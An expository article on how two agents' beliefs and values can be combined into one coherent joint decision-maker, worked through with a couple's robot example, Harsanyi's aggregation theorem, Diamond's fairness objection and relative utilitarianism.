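# Combining two agents' beliefs and values into one decision-maker

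## What it would take to make one decision-maker out of two

Two agents with their own beliefs and values sometimes have to act through a single decision-maker. Business partners act through a company, allied states through a joint command, and a couple may share one household robot. Decision theorists and welfare economists ask when such a decision-maker can have a single set of beliefs and a single set of values that respect what the two agents agree on, and what the agents must give up when it cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. On the standard view, an agent's beliefs and values together determine what it chooses.

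Theorists of social welfare were late to consider uncertainty. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that the classical theorems about markets and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about social choice assume that everyone knows and agrees on what the options are. The economist John Harsanyi dropped that assumption in two papers, published in 1953 and 1955, and most later work on the problem starts from them.

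Alice and Bob are a couple whose robot packs their bag before a long walk, and it must decide whether to include an umbrella. They may disagree about how likely rain is, and Bob minds getting wet less than Alice does. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study a similar case, in which one robot makes decisions for two people. What probability does the robot assign to rain, and how bad does it consider getting wet?

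The couple might try to avoid the question by having the robot follow Alice on Mondays and Bob on Tuesdays. The robot would then give up a little money on Monday to exchange a sun hat for an umbrella, and a little more on Tuesday to change back, though nobody had learned anything new about the weather. No single probability of rain and scale of values fits both choices. Other patterns of choice do fit, and the owners of a robot with such a pattern can work out from a few numbers what it will do in a situation they never discussed. Whether the robot believes and wants anything in particular therefore depends on whether one set of probabilities and values fits its choices.

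### States, acts and expected utility

A *state* is a way the world might turn out that the decision-maker doesn't control, such as rain or no rain. An *act* is an option, described by the outcome it gives in each state. Packing the umbrella gives a dry but encumbered walk in both states, while leaving it behind gives a wet walk if it rains and a dry, unencumbered one if it doesn't. A *utility* is a number representing how good an agent finds an outcome. The umbrella example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which has a single walker and two alternative sets of utilities. Here, Alice has one set and Bob has the other.

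| Outcome | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, hands free | 10 | 8 |
| Dry, carrying the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the agent's probabilities for the states:

EU(act) = p(rain) · u(outcome if it rains) + p(dry) · u(outcome if it stays dry)

Suppose Alice and Bob both think the probability of rain is 0.6. For Alice, packing the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 10 = 4, so she wants it packed. For Bob, packing it is worth 4 and leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 8 = 4.4, so he wants it left. They share a forecast and rank the three outcomes in the same order, but they disagree because carrying the umbrella is halfway between the worst and best outcomes for Alice and only a third of the way up for Bob.

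Unlike an act, a *lottery* has outcomes with known probabilities that both agents accept. Economists speak of "risk" when the probabilities are given, as in roulette, and "uncertainty" when they are not, as in a horse race. Mongin and Pivato admit that this usage clashes with ordinary English, but the distinction matters here because Alice and Bob use the same probabilities at roulette and probably different ones at a horse race.

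### What a utility number measures

"Halfway" and "a third of the way" can be defined precisely in terms of choice. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) builds a utility scale for someone who prefers bananas to strawberries and strawberries to coconuts. A banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0. The utility of a strawberry is the probability *s* at which this person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a lottery that yields a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. By the same method, Alice is indifferent between a dry walk with the umbrella and a lottery that gives her the best walk with probability 1/2 and the worst otherwise. For Bob, that probability is 1/3.

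A utility function has no natural zero or unit, because the choice of bananas and coconuts as the ends of the scale is arbitrary. Choosing other endpoints multiplies every utility by a positive constant and then adds a constant, much like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and leaves the order of all lotteries unchanged. For example, doubling Alice's utilities and adding 3 raises her utility for packing the umbrella from 5 to 13 and for leaving it from 4 to 11, so she still prefers to pack it.

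This freedom is harmless for one agent, but it can change what a joint agent decides. If the robot simply adds the couple's expected utilities, packing the umbrella gets 5 + 4 = 9 and leaving it gets 4 + 4.4 = 8.4, so the robot packs it. Multiplying Bob's numbers by ten doesn't change his preferences, but packing then gets 5 + 40 = 45 and leaving gets 4 + 44 = 48, so the robot leaves the umbrella at home. Philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal utility comparisons. Fixing each agent's *weight*, the factor by which its expected utility counts in the joint agent's decisions, requires a further judgement or convention.

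### From choices back to beliefs and values

Why expect anyone's choices to fit this formula? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer for lotteries in 1944. They proved that an agent prefers lotteries with higher expected utility, for some utility function, if its preferences meet four conditions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk put them in plain words:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
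- *Transitivity*: rankings carry over along a chain, so an agent who ranks tea no lower than coffee, and coffee no lower than milk, ranks tea no lower than milk.
- *Continuity*: if a first option is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and some other mixture of them is worse.
- *Independence*: if one option is better than another, adding the same chance of a third option to both does not change which is better.

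The utility function that results is unique apart from its zero and unit.

Critics single out the independence condition. If Alice prefers a walk by the river to a walk in the woods, independence requires her to prefer "heads the river, tails we stay at home" to "heads the woods, tails we stay at home". The chance of staying at home is the same in both, so it can't affect which she prefers. This seems reasonable for one person, but less so for a joint agent with a single concert ticket to give away. If the agent finds it equally good for Alice or Bob to get the ticket, independence requires it to consider a coin toss between them exactly as good as giving the ticket directly to either one. Anyone who thinks the toss is better because it is fairer has to reject independence. The economist Peter Diamond made this kind of objection in 1967.

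Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated the probabilities in a lottery as given, so their theorem derives an agent's values but not its beliefs. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both from preferences among acts, without assuming any probabilities. His key step was to infer beliefs from preferences between bets. If Alice would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a train is late, she thinks rain is more likely. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy seven axioms, they determine exactly one probability function and a utility function that is again unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

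In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter way to derive an agent's probabilities from her preferences, by mixing acts with lotteries. In their setting, an act can give the agent a ticket for a roulette wheel in each state instead of a fixed prize, and she does not care whether the wheel spins before or after the state is revealed. If Alice is indifferent between winning a prize on a 60% spin and winning the same prize if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.6.

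These derivations need one more condition, *state-independence*, which means that an outcome has the same utility in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone who can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racquet before an outing with friends. The bathing suit is worth more if the friends go to the beach, so the outcome has to be described as "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" rather than "I have a bathing suit". Describing outcomes in this detail creates a problem, because Savage also needs, for every outcome, an act that yields it in every state. R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected in 1965 that some such acts are absurd. An example is an act that brings everyone total bliss even in states where a meteor has wiped out humanity.

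Without state-independence, however, an agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from its choices. Suppose Alice gives rain a probability of 0.6 and has the utilities in the table. Someone else gives rain a probability of 0.5, but has utilities that are 1.2 times Alice's when it rains and 0.8 times Alice's when it stays dry. Since 0.5 · 1.2 = 0.6 and 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4, the two compute the same expected utility for every act and make the same choices, even though their beliefs differ.

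A *coherent agent* is one whose choices maximise expected utility for one probability function and one utility function that does not vary with the state. Several philosophers, among them Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have objected that fitting this description is different from actually having those degrees of belief. But even if a joint agent only has to fit the description, the problem is hard, because it is difficult to find any pair of functions that fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) also lists infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk as the main challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences.

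### Respecting what both agents prefer

A joint agent can be coherent without serving the two people it acts for. For example, a robot that wanted Alice and Bob to get as wet as possible could be perfectly coherent. The Pareto requirement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, ties the agent to the two people's preferences. It has a weaker and a stronger version.

The *weak Pareto condition* holds if the joint agent strictly prefers one option to another whenever both agents do. The *strong Pareto condition* also requires the joint agent to be indifferent whenever both agents are, and to follow one agent's strict preference whenever the other does not oppose it. A robot that copied Alice's beliefs and values, an *autocratic solution*, would satisfy the weak condition, because it would share any strict preference that Alice and Bob both had. But if Alice were indifferent between two routes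 and Bob preferred one, the robot would be indifferent too, which violates the strong condition because Bob's preference should break the tie. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk take the strong condition to express ethical individualism, the view that the evaluation of options depends only on how good they are for the individuals.

Both conditions leave open *when* the agents judge. Ex ante, before the uncertainty is resolved, each agent ranks acts by expected utility, using its own probabilities. Ex post, after it is resolved, each agent judges the actual results. Suppose Alice gives rain a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.2, and they consider a bet in which Bob pays Alice £10 if it rains and Alice pays Bob £10 if it does not. Alice expects to gain £2 and Bob expects to gain £6, so if each cares only about the money and values every pound equally, both prefer the bet to no bet ex ante. Ex post,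 whether or not it rains, one of them has lost £10 and would prefer no bet.

Mongin and Pivato explain that one can respect unanimity both ex ante and ex post under risk, but not in general under uncertainty. Some philosophers and legal theorists, including Wlodek Rabinowicz and Matthew Adler, respond by keeping the Pareto condition for outcomes and rejecting it for uncertain prospects. Harsanyi applies the condition ex ante, as do Critch and Russell, who call the two agents "principals". In their definition, a policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy raises one principal's expected utility without lowering the other's. The principals compute these expectations in advance from their own beliefs, which may differ.

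### Four cases

Alice and Bob may share both beliefs and values, differ only in values, differ only in beliefs, or differ in both. One piece of algebra from Mongin and Pivato separates the cases. If Alice, Bob and the robot are all coherent, and the robot satisfies the strong Pareto condition ex ante, then its expected utility for every act must equal a weighted sum of theirs, apart from a constant. Write *a* and *b* for the weights, *x* for an act's outcome if it rains and *y* for its outcome if it stays dry. The weighted sum has four terms:

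a · p_A(rain) · u_A(x) + a · p_A(dry) · u_A(y) + b · p_B(rain) · u_B(x) + b · p_B(dry) · u_B(y)

A coherent robot with probabilities *p* and utilities *u* has only two:

p(rain) · u(x) + p(dry) · u(y)

The four terms have to collapse into two for every possible act at once.

If Alice and Bob share both beliefs and values, the robot copies them and the matter is closed.

If they differ only in values, the common probabilities factor out, and the robot's utility for each outcome is a · u_A + b · u_B. With both weights at 1, this gives 18 for the free dry walk, 9 for the umbrella and 2 for the wet walk. If the probability of rain is 0.6, packing the umbrella has an expected utility of 9 and leaving it has 8.4, as before. Harsanyi's theorem covers this case.

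If they differ only in beliefs, the common utilities factor out instead. Suppose both have Alice's utilities, but Alice gives rain a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.2. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 under Alice's probabilities and 8 under Bob's, for an average of 6. A robot that used the average probability of rain, 0.4, would also get 6, and it would leave the umbrella because packing it is worth only 5. Taking a weighted arithmetic average of probabilities is called *linear pooling*.

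If they differ in both probabilities and utilities, neither factors out. If Bob has his own utilities again and his probability stays at 0.2, leaving the umbrella is worth 6.8 to him and packing it is worth 4. With equal weights, the sum is 10.8 for leaving and 9 for packing, so the robot can still make this one choice. But Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that no single probability function and utility function can reproduce its verdicts across all acts. It is not unusual for a couple to disagree about both the forecast and how bad it is to get wet, and Mongin and Pivato call the result an impossibility theorem because it would rule such couples out.

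## Combining values when beliefs are shared

If Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities, every act is the same lottery for both of them, and their robot only has to combine their utilities. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved that if the robot is coherent and respects what Alice and Bob agree on, it must maximise a weighted sum of their expected utilities. Only the weights remain open. Few people dispute the proof, but there is disagreement about whether the robot should be coherent and what the sum means.

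### The theorem

Take a set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. Suppose that Alice, Bob and the robot each rank these lotteries in line with von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so that expected utilities U_A, U_B and V represent their rankings. Suppose also that the robot is indifferent between two lotteries whenever Alice and Bob both are, a condition that economists call *Pareto indifference*. Then there are numbers a, b and c such that, for every lottery p,

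V(p) = a · U_A(p) + b · U_B(p) + c

The constant c never affects a choice. The weights a and b can have any sign if Pareto indifference is the only link between the robot and the couple. A robot with both weights at −1 would minimize the couple's total, yet still be indifferent whenever they both were. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem used only Pareto indifference, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that he suggested a stronger condition in a footnote. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato lists what some stronger conditions add. The table adds the weak Pareto condition to his list.

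| Condition on the joint agent | Weights |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference only | Positive, zero or negative |
| If both agents find one option at least as good as another, so does the joint agent | Positive or zero |
| Weak Pareto condition | Positive or zero, but not both zero |
| Strong Pareto condition | Both positive |

The weights are unique, apart from a common scaling factor, if each agent has a preference about something to which the other is indifferent. If Alice, Bob and the robot all had the same utility function, weights of 1/2 and 1/2 would describe the robot, but so would 2 and −1. In such cases, weights that match the table's description always exist, but other weights also fit.

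The weak Pareto row needs one extra assumption to yield Pareto indifference, which is that Alice and Bob share a strict preference between at least one pair of lotteries. The online essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives the argument. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more.) Suppose Alice and Bob are indifferent between lotteries p and q, and both prefer a good dinner to a bad one. Mix a small chance of the good dinner into p and an equal chance of the bad dinner into q. Both now prefer the modified p, so the robot must too, however small the chance. By continuity, the robot can't strictly prefer the original q to the original p. Swapping the two dinners shows that it can't strictly prefer p to q either.

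### A proof for two agents

Each lottery can be plotted as a point (x, y), where x is Alice's expected utility and y is Bob's. Mixing two lotteries p and q gives a point on the straight line between theirs, so the achievable points form a region without dents or holes. The height above each point represents the robot's expected utility.

1. *Each point has only one height.* If two lotteries share a point, Alice is indifferent between them and so is Bob. By Pareto indifference, the robot is indifferent too.
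2. *The height changes at a constant rate along any straight line.* The robot maximises expected utility, so its utility for a mixture is the average of its utilities for the parts: V(t·p + (1−t)·q) = t·V(p) + (1−t)·V(q).
3. *The heights lie on a flat plane.* Choose three achievable points that don't lie on one line. Exactly one plane, with height ax + by + c, passes through their three heights. Every point in the triangle between them is a mixture of the corners, so by step 2 its height is on the plane as well. From any achievable point outside the triangle, draw a line through the triangle's interior. The height changes at a constant rate along this line and matches the plane inside the triangle, so it matches the plane at the outside point too.
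4. *The Pareto conditions fix the signs.* From a point inside the region, move slightly to the right. Alice gains and Bob is unaffected, so under the strong Pareto condition the height must rise, which makes a positive. Moving up makes b positive in the same way. The weak condition covers only moves that benefit both. If Alice gains one unit for every ε that Bob gains, the height changes in proportion to a + εb. This must be positive for every positive ε, however small, so a can't be negative. The same goes for b, and they can't both be zero because a + b must be positive.

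If all the achievable points lie on one line, many planes pass through their heights, and the weights are not unique.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the sum another way. Suppose one coin toss decides whether Alice and Bob both get a treat or neither does, and another decides which of them gets one. Each has a half chance of a treat under either toss, so if they care only about their own treats, the robot must be indifferent between the tosses and can't care whether Alice and Bob get the same result. Set its utility for no treats at 0. Because each outcome of a toss has a half chance, its utility for both getting treats must then equal its utility for only Alice getting one plus its utility for only Bob getting one. This argument assumes that any outcome for Alice can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi's proof relied on the same assumption without stating it, as Resnik noticed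 in 1983, but the proof from the graph doesn't depend on it.

### Opera, football or a film

The couple have one free evening, and the robot books it for them.

| Evening | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: opera | 1 | 0 |
| B: football match | 0 | 1 |
| C: film | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A utility of 0.6 for the film means that each of them is indifferent between the film and a lottery with a 60% chance of their own favourite and a 40% chance of the other's. If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, the opera scores w, the match scores 1 − w, and the film scores 0.6 for any w. The robot books the opera if w is above 0.6, the match if w is below 0.4, and the film in between.

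On the graph, the three evenings are the corners of a triangle. The weights set the slope of the lines of equal score, and the robot picks the corner that touches the highest line. Its choice therefore changes abruptly as the weights change. The robot chooses the film when Alice's weight is anywhere from 0.41 to 0.59, but switches to the opera by 0.61. At exactly 0.6, the opera, the film and every lottery between them tie.

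If the film were worth only 0.4 to each of them, the robot would not choose it under any weights, since either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5. Alice and Bob would have no reason to complain, because both would prefer a coin toss between the opera and the match, which is worth 0.5 to each. But the robot never strictly prefers the toss. With equal weights, the opera, the match and the toss all score 0.5, and with unequal weights the robot books the evening that the more heavily weighted partner prefers.

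### Must the joint agent obey independence?

Suppose the robot multiplies the couple's expected utilities instead of adding them, a rule familiar from bargaining theory. The opera scores 1 · 0 = 0 and the match scores 0 · 1 = 0. A coin toss between them gives each partner an expected utility of 0.5, so it scores 0.25. No coherent agent could rank the options this way, because a toss between two options of equal utility has that same utility. Choosing the toss over the match just moves half the probability from the match to the opera. The robot is indifferent between the two, so by independence this change shouldn't matter.

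The product rule meets every condition in Harsanyi's theorem except independence. It gives a complete, transitive and continuous ranking. It respects Pareto indifference because it depends only on the two expected utilities, and it satisfies the weak Pareto condition because the product rises whenever both expected utilities rise. So without independence, the surface over the graph can be curved, and the remaining conditions no longer imply a weighted sum.

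A robot with this rule has trouble carrying out its own decisions. If the coin toss picks the opera, the opera scores 0 and another toss scores 0.25, so the robot tosses again. The same happens if the toss picks the match. The robot can stop only if it counts the chances that existed before the toss.

Maximising the lower of the two expected utilities can also leave both partners worse off, as a case adapted from the discussion of the CEV essay shows. Suppose the film is not on, and staying at home is worth 0.25 to each of them. There will be tickets for either the match or the opera, with an even chance of each, and they don't yet know which. A robot that follows this rule keeps them at home in either case, since going out leaves one of them with 0, so each expects 0.25. A robot that adds their utilities with equal weights sends them out in either case, so each expects 0.5, and both would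 choose this robot in advance.

The product rule does just as badly here if the robot applies it to each choice separately. If the robot instead applies it to whole plans in advance, going out scores higher, at 0.25 against 0.0625. But the robot then has to stick to that plan, even though it would choose differently if it reapplied the rule once the tickets are known.

The same discussion describes a case that supports the opposite conclusion. One agent wants 90% of the universe converted into paperclips, another wants 90% converted into staples, and each would have a 30% chance of winning a fight. If a joint agent must leave neither of them worse off than fighting would, it can't choose paperclips or staples for certain. It can choose an even lottery between the two, which gives each agent a 50% chance of getting what it wants. The joint agent therefore has to prefer the lottery to either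 certain outcome, which violates independence.

### Diamond's objection and its replies

Diamond's objection, illustrated earlier with a single concert ticket, was moral. If the ticket is worth 1 to whoever gets it, a robot that adds utilities with equal weights assigns a total of 1 both to giving it to Alice and to tossing a coin for it. Diamond wanted Bob to get a "fair shake", and he concluded that the joint agent should not have to follow expected utility theory.

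Harsanyi answered in a 1975 paper that welfare economists have no special exemption from rationality, and that whoever judges for society must meet the same standards as everyone else. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, replied that this assumed what was in dispute, since the example is a test of what those standards are. Mongin and Pivato find Harsanyi's second reply deeper. He argued that a "great lottery of life" had already given everyone an equal chance of being Alice or Bob, before anyone knew who would be which, so a further toss adds nothing. Simon Grant and colleagues countered in 2010 that a lottery over who one is need not obey the same rules as a lottery over what one gets. Harsanyi's reply is also little comfort to an actual Bob, who already knows which position he has.

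Another response is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Perhaps going without a ticket after a fair toss is worth 0.2 to Bob, while going without because the robot passed him over is worth 0, and the same is true of Alice. The toss then gives a total of 1.2 whoever wins, against 1 for handing the ticket to Alice. The robot remains coherent, and after tossing once it has no reason to toss again. This works if Alice and Bob themselves care about fair treatment, but it doesn't satisfy someone who thinks the robot should be fair even when neither of them minds. The theorem also covers every lottery over the outcomes, including one that yields "no ticket after a fair toss" with certainty, and it is hard to say what that lottery would be.

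Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal accepted Diamond's point and in 1992 worked out what could replace independence. They assumed that if the joint agent is indifferent between two options on which the individuals disagree, it prefers a lottery between them to either one. They also assumed that a 75–25 lottery between two equally good options is as good as a 25–75 lottery. With the Pareto condition, these assumptions produce a score that can contain the expected utilities, their squares and their products. The product rule is a simple example. It gives 0.75 · 0.25 = 0.1875 to both unequal lotteries between the opera and the match, and 0.25 to an even toss.

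All these rules depend only on each person's chances. Someone who cares about equality may care more about outcomes, and may prefer a toss that gives either both partners a ticket or neither over one that gives a ticket to exactly one. Marc Fleurbaey proposed a rule of this kind in 2010. For each state, it finds the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution, and then averages these levels over the states. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had tried in 1997 to satisfy concerns about both chances and outcomes by scoring each option under several sets of weights, which can differ between states, and keeping the lowest score. The table compares the rules, using square roots to measure inequality in Fleurbaey's rule and Mongin and Pivato's weights for the rule that keeps the lowest score.

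| Option | Sum | Product | Average of equal levels | Lowest of several weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets a ticket | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| A toss decides who gets one | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| A toss decides whether both get one | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Fleurbaey's rule is indifferent between the first two options, so Diamond's complaint applies to it as well. The complaint also applies to any other joint agent that treats Alice and Bob symmetrically and is indifferent between two options whenever their results are equally good in every state. Under both options, one person has a ticket and the other doesn't, however the coin lands, so such an agent is indifferent between them.

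A joint agent that cares about final equality can also act against the preferences of both people it serves. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a coin toss gives one partner a utility of 9 and the other 81, so each expects 45. Another toss gives them 25 and 64, so each expects 44.5. Both partners prefer the first toss, but Fleurbaey's rule, again with square roots, favours the second because it scores the first at 36 and the second at 42.25. The CEV essay makes the more general point that a coherent AI may make a choice everyone opposes if it adds a term for equality to everybody's own utilities.

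### What does the sum measure?

Harsanyi believed his theorem gave a new foundation to utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Sen objected that the theorem is about how preferences can be represented and doesn't connect the numbers in the sum with welfare. The standard version of this objection is now the one in John Weymark's 1991 paper *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

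Suppose Alice would rather have an even chance of $1,000 or nothing than $500 for certain. Her utility must then rise more between $500 and $1,000 than between nothing and $500. This describes her attitude to risk, but it doesn't show that the second $500 adds more to her welfare than the first. Her ranking of lotteries can also be described without expected utilities. For example, the cubes of her expected utilities put every lottery in the same order. Weymark argued that the use of expected utilities is therefore arbitrary, and that we can't draw ethical conclusions from the fact that they combine by addition.

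Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of welfare. If Alice and Bob each have 5 units of welfare, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has none, the sum is about 3.2, although total welfare is the same. A joint agent that adds these utilities therefore gives priority to the worse off, which many utilitarians reject. People with such utilities are also cautious about their own welfare, preferring 5 units for certain to an even chance of 10 or none. Harsanyi's theorem thus makes the joint agent's attitude to inequality in welfare depend on the individuals' attitude to risk in their own welfare.

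Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to close the gap between utility and welfare. They start with a classical utilitarian who already has measures of Alice's and Bob's welfare, w_A and w_B, and ranks certain outcomes by their total. At first, these measures only have to put outcomes in the same order as the couple's utilities, so Alice's utility is some increasing function f_A of her welfare, and Bob's is some increasing function f_B of his. Fleurbaey and Mongin then assume that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to lotteries while obeying von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian's utility is a weighted sum of the couple's utilities. For certain outcomes it must also be a function f of total welfare, so, leaving out a constant,

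f(w_A + w_B) = a · f_A(w_A) + b · f_B(w_B)

If one unit of welfare moves from Alice to Bob, the total stays the same, so Bob's term must rise by exactly as much as Alice's falls, wherever the two started. Given continuity and enough independent variation in their welfare, this is possible only if f_A and f_B are straight lines. Utility is then welfare on a different scale, and every coherent joint agent that respects Pareto indifference maximises a weighted sum of welfare. This result is weaker than classical utilitarianism because the weights may be unequal.

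The argument depends on the assumption that the utilitarian ranking extends to lotteries. This assumption fails for people whose utility is the square root of their welfare, because two outcomes with the same total welfare can then differ in total utility. Anyone who thinks that real people are like this will reject the assumption. Fleurbaey and Mongin answer that Harsanyi could not consistently reject it, and that they know of no other utilitarian theorist who would. They take more seriously the objection that the conditions on lotteries are unattractive in themselves, and cite Diamond on this point.

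Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, doubts that there is a real disagreement. Someone who calls one box "twice the size" of another might mean twice the height or twice the volume, and until the speaker chooses, there is no fact about which is right. Greaves argues that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory offered a scale for it. On this view, Harsanyi was free to adopt that scale, and the dispute is a minor one about what "well-being" means.

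### What matters for a working joint agent

The robot that books the couple's evening needs a rule for choosing among lotteries, and most of the debate about welfare doesn't affect those choices. They are the same whether or not 0.6 measures how much Alice enjoys a film. They are also the same if someone describes them with the cube of the weighted sum, as long as all the sums are positive. The debate does matter if the couple want equal amounts of welfare to count equally, because setting the weights then requires a measure of welfare that the theorem doesn't provide.

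Diamond's objection, on the other hand, affects what the robot does. If Alice and Bob care about fair procedures, they can include this in the utilities they give it. If the film is not on and they only want equal chances, they can toss a coin before switching the robot on, and give most of the weight to Alice if it lands heads and to Bob if it lands tails. The robot is coherent either way, and each partner expects 0.5. Commenters on the CEV essay discuss this solution for the agents who want paperclips and staples. One objects that the agents have to pick the lottery themselves, and that the resulting AI doesn't embody their joint preferences. That seems right, but it matters little to the pair if neither can back out after the toss.

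### Without expected utility

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, prove a related theorem without completeness, continuity or independence. In exchange, they assume from the start that a single ranking covers everybody's *prospects*, meaning what a lottery offers to one person. This ranking allows comparisons between Alice's position and Bob's, though it may leave some pairs of prospects unranked. Three conditions connect it to the joint agent's ranking of lotteries:

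- If every person faces the same prospect in two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good.
- If everyone is certain to end up equally well off, the joint agent ranks lotteries as the individual ranking does.
- If a lottery is a mixture of two others, swapping people's positions within one of them makes no difference.

For Alice and Bob, the proof is short. Any lottery can be replaced with an even chance of that lottery or a copy in which Alice and Bob have swapped places. By the condition on swapping, this mixture is as good as the original. It gives both of them the same prospect, an even mixture of their two original prospects. It is therefore as good as a lottery that gives each of them this prospect and guarantees that they end up equal. The joint agent ranks lotteries that guarantee equality as the individual ranking does, so it has to rank all lotteries by the average prospect, as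 if it had an even chance of being Alice or Bob.

If the individual ranking satisfies independence, the joint agent maximises expected total utility, although the utilities may be lists of numbers instead of single numbers. Without independence, the joint agent may rank outcomes in ways philosophers and economists usually regard as egalitarian. But it still can't satisfy Diamond, because giving Alice the ticket and tossing a coin for it both offer an average prospect of a half chance, so the joint agent is indifferent between them.

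The shared ranking is a strong assumption for two agents who disagree about what is valuable. McCarthy and colleagues say that Harsanyi's original theorem, which does not require it, can be the better choice in such cases. In a 2019 companion paper, they extend that theorem by dropping completeness and continuity while keeping independence.

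## Where the weights come from

By Harsanyi's theorem, Alice and Bob's robot must maximise a · U_A + b · U_B, but any two positive weights satisfy the theorem's conditions. The ratio a/b is the number of units of Bob's utility the robot will give up for one unit of Alice's. The umbrella example showed that these units can change without any change in what Bob wants, so "Alice and Bob count equally" has no meaning until someone fixes the units. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that one can always choose scales with the weights built in, so that the robot just adds the two utilities.

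The weights follow if the couple already agree on a trade-off. For instance, if they think the robot should be indifferent between the opera and the match, their weights on the 0–1 scales must be equal. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1971 that a social ranking people judge to be fair yields comparisons between them in this way. John Broome replied in 1987 that the theorem presupposes such comparisons, and Jacob Nebel argued in 2022 that it neither presupposes nor implies them. Whoever is right, Jeffrey's method is of little use to a couple who can't agree on a trade-off. The two main alternatives are a common scale and a bargain.

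### A common scale

*Relative utilitarianism* gives each agent's worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, then adds the agents' utilities with equal weights. On these scales, a dry walk with the umbrella is worth 1/2 to Alice and 1/3 to Bob. If the probability of rain is 0.6, packing the umbrella scores 0.83 and leaving it scores 0.80, so the robot packs it. Multiplying Bob's original numbers by ten no longer affects the result, because the rescaling cancels it.

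Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the usual arguments for putting everyone's utilities on a common scale. Doing so resembles giving each voter one vote, stops anyone from gaining influence by reporting enormous utilities, and focuses on how much of their greatest possible satisfaction each person gets. One objection Aziz reports is that a common scale still compares utilities between people, which many economists consider meaningless.

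The choice of endpoints causes a more practical problem. Suppose a karaoke bar opens. Alice dreads karaoke so much that she is indifferent between a certain trip to the football match and a lottery with a 90% chance of the opera and a 10% chance of karaoke. On her old scale, karaoke is worth −9. Bob likes karaoke no better than the opera.

| Evening | Alice, old scale | Bob | Old total | Alice, new scale | New total |
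|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Football match | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Film | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 1.56 |
| Karaoke | −9 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The robot switches from the film to the football match, although nobody wants karaoke and nobody has changed their mind about the other evenings. Alice dreads karaoke so much that including it makes her scale ten times wider, which shrinks the differences between her remaining options. If she says instead that karaoke is no worse than the match, the robot books the film again, which she prefers. A common scale removes the incentive to inflate all of one's utilities, but an agent can still gain by misreporting the worst one.

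Kenneth Arrow called this kind of rule "extremely unsatisfactory" in 1951 because an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, accept that other options matter. They argue that if preferences are the only evidence, we can learn how strongly Alice prefers the opera to the match only by comparing both with something else. They therefore weaken Arrow's condition that irrelevant alternatives make no difference. They also weaken his other conditions, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions.

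They also assume that the set of alternatives is broad enough to include the best and worst that could happen to each person. Opening a karaoke bar then doesn't change the weights, because far worse things are already in the set. But Alice's influence over an ordinary evening depends on how she feels about catastrophes. If she fears them more than Bob does, relative to their interest in operas and films, the robot gives her tastes less weight every night.

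Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, propose measuring each person's range only over the Pareto-optimal options. Karaoke isn't one of them, since Alice and Bob both prefer the match, so the robot goes back to the film. But if Bob came to like karaoke slightly more than football, it would be Pareto-optimal, Alice's range would widen again, and the robot would book the match.

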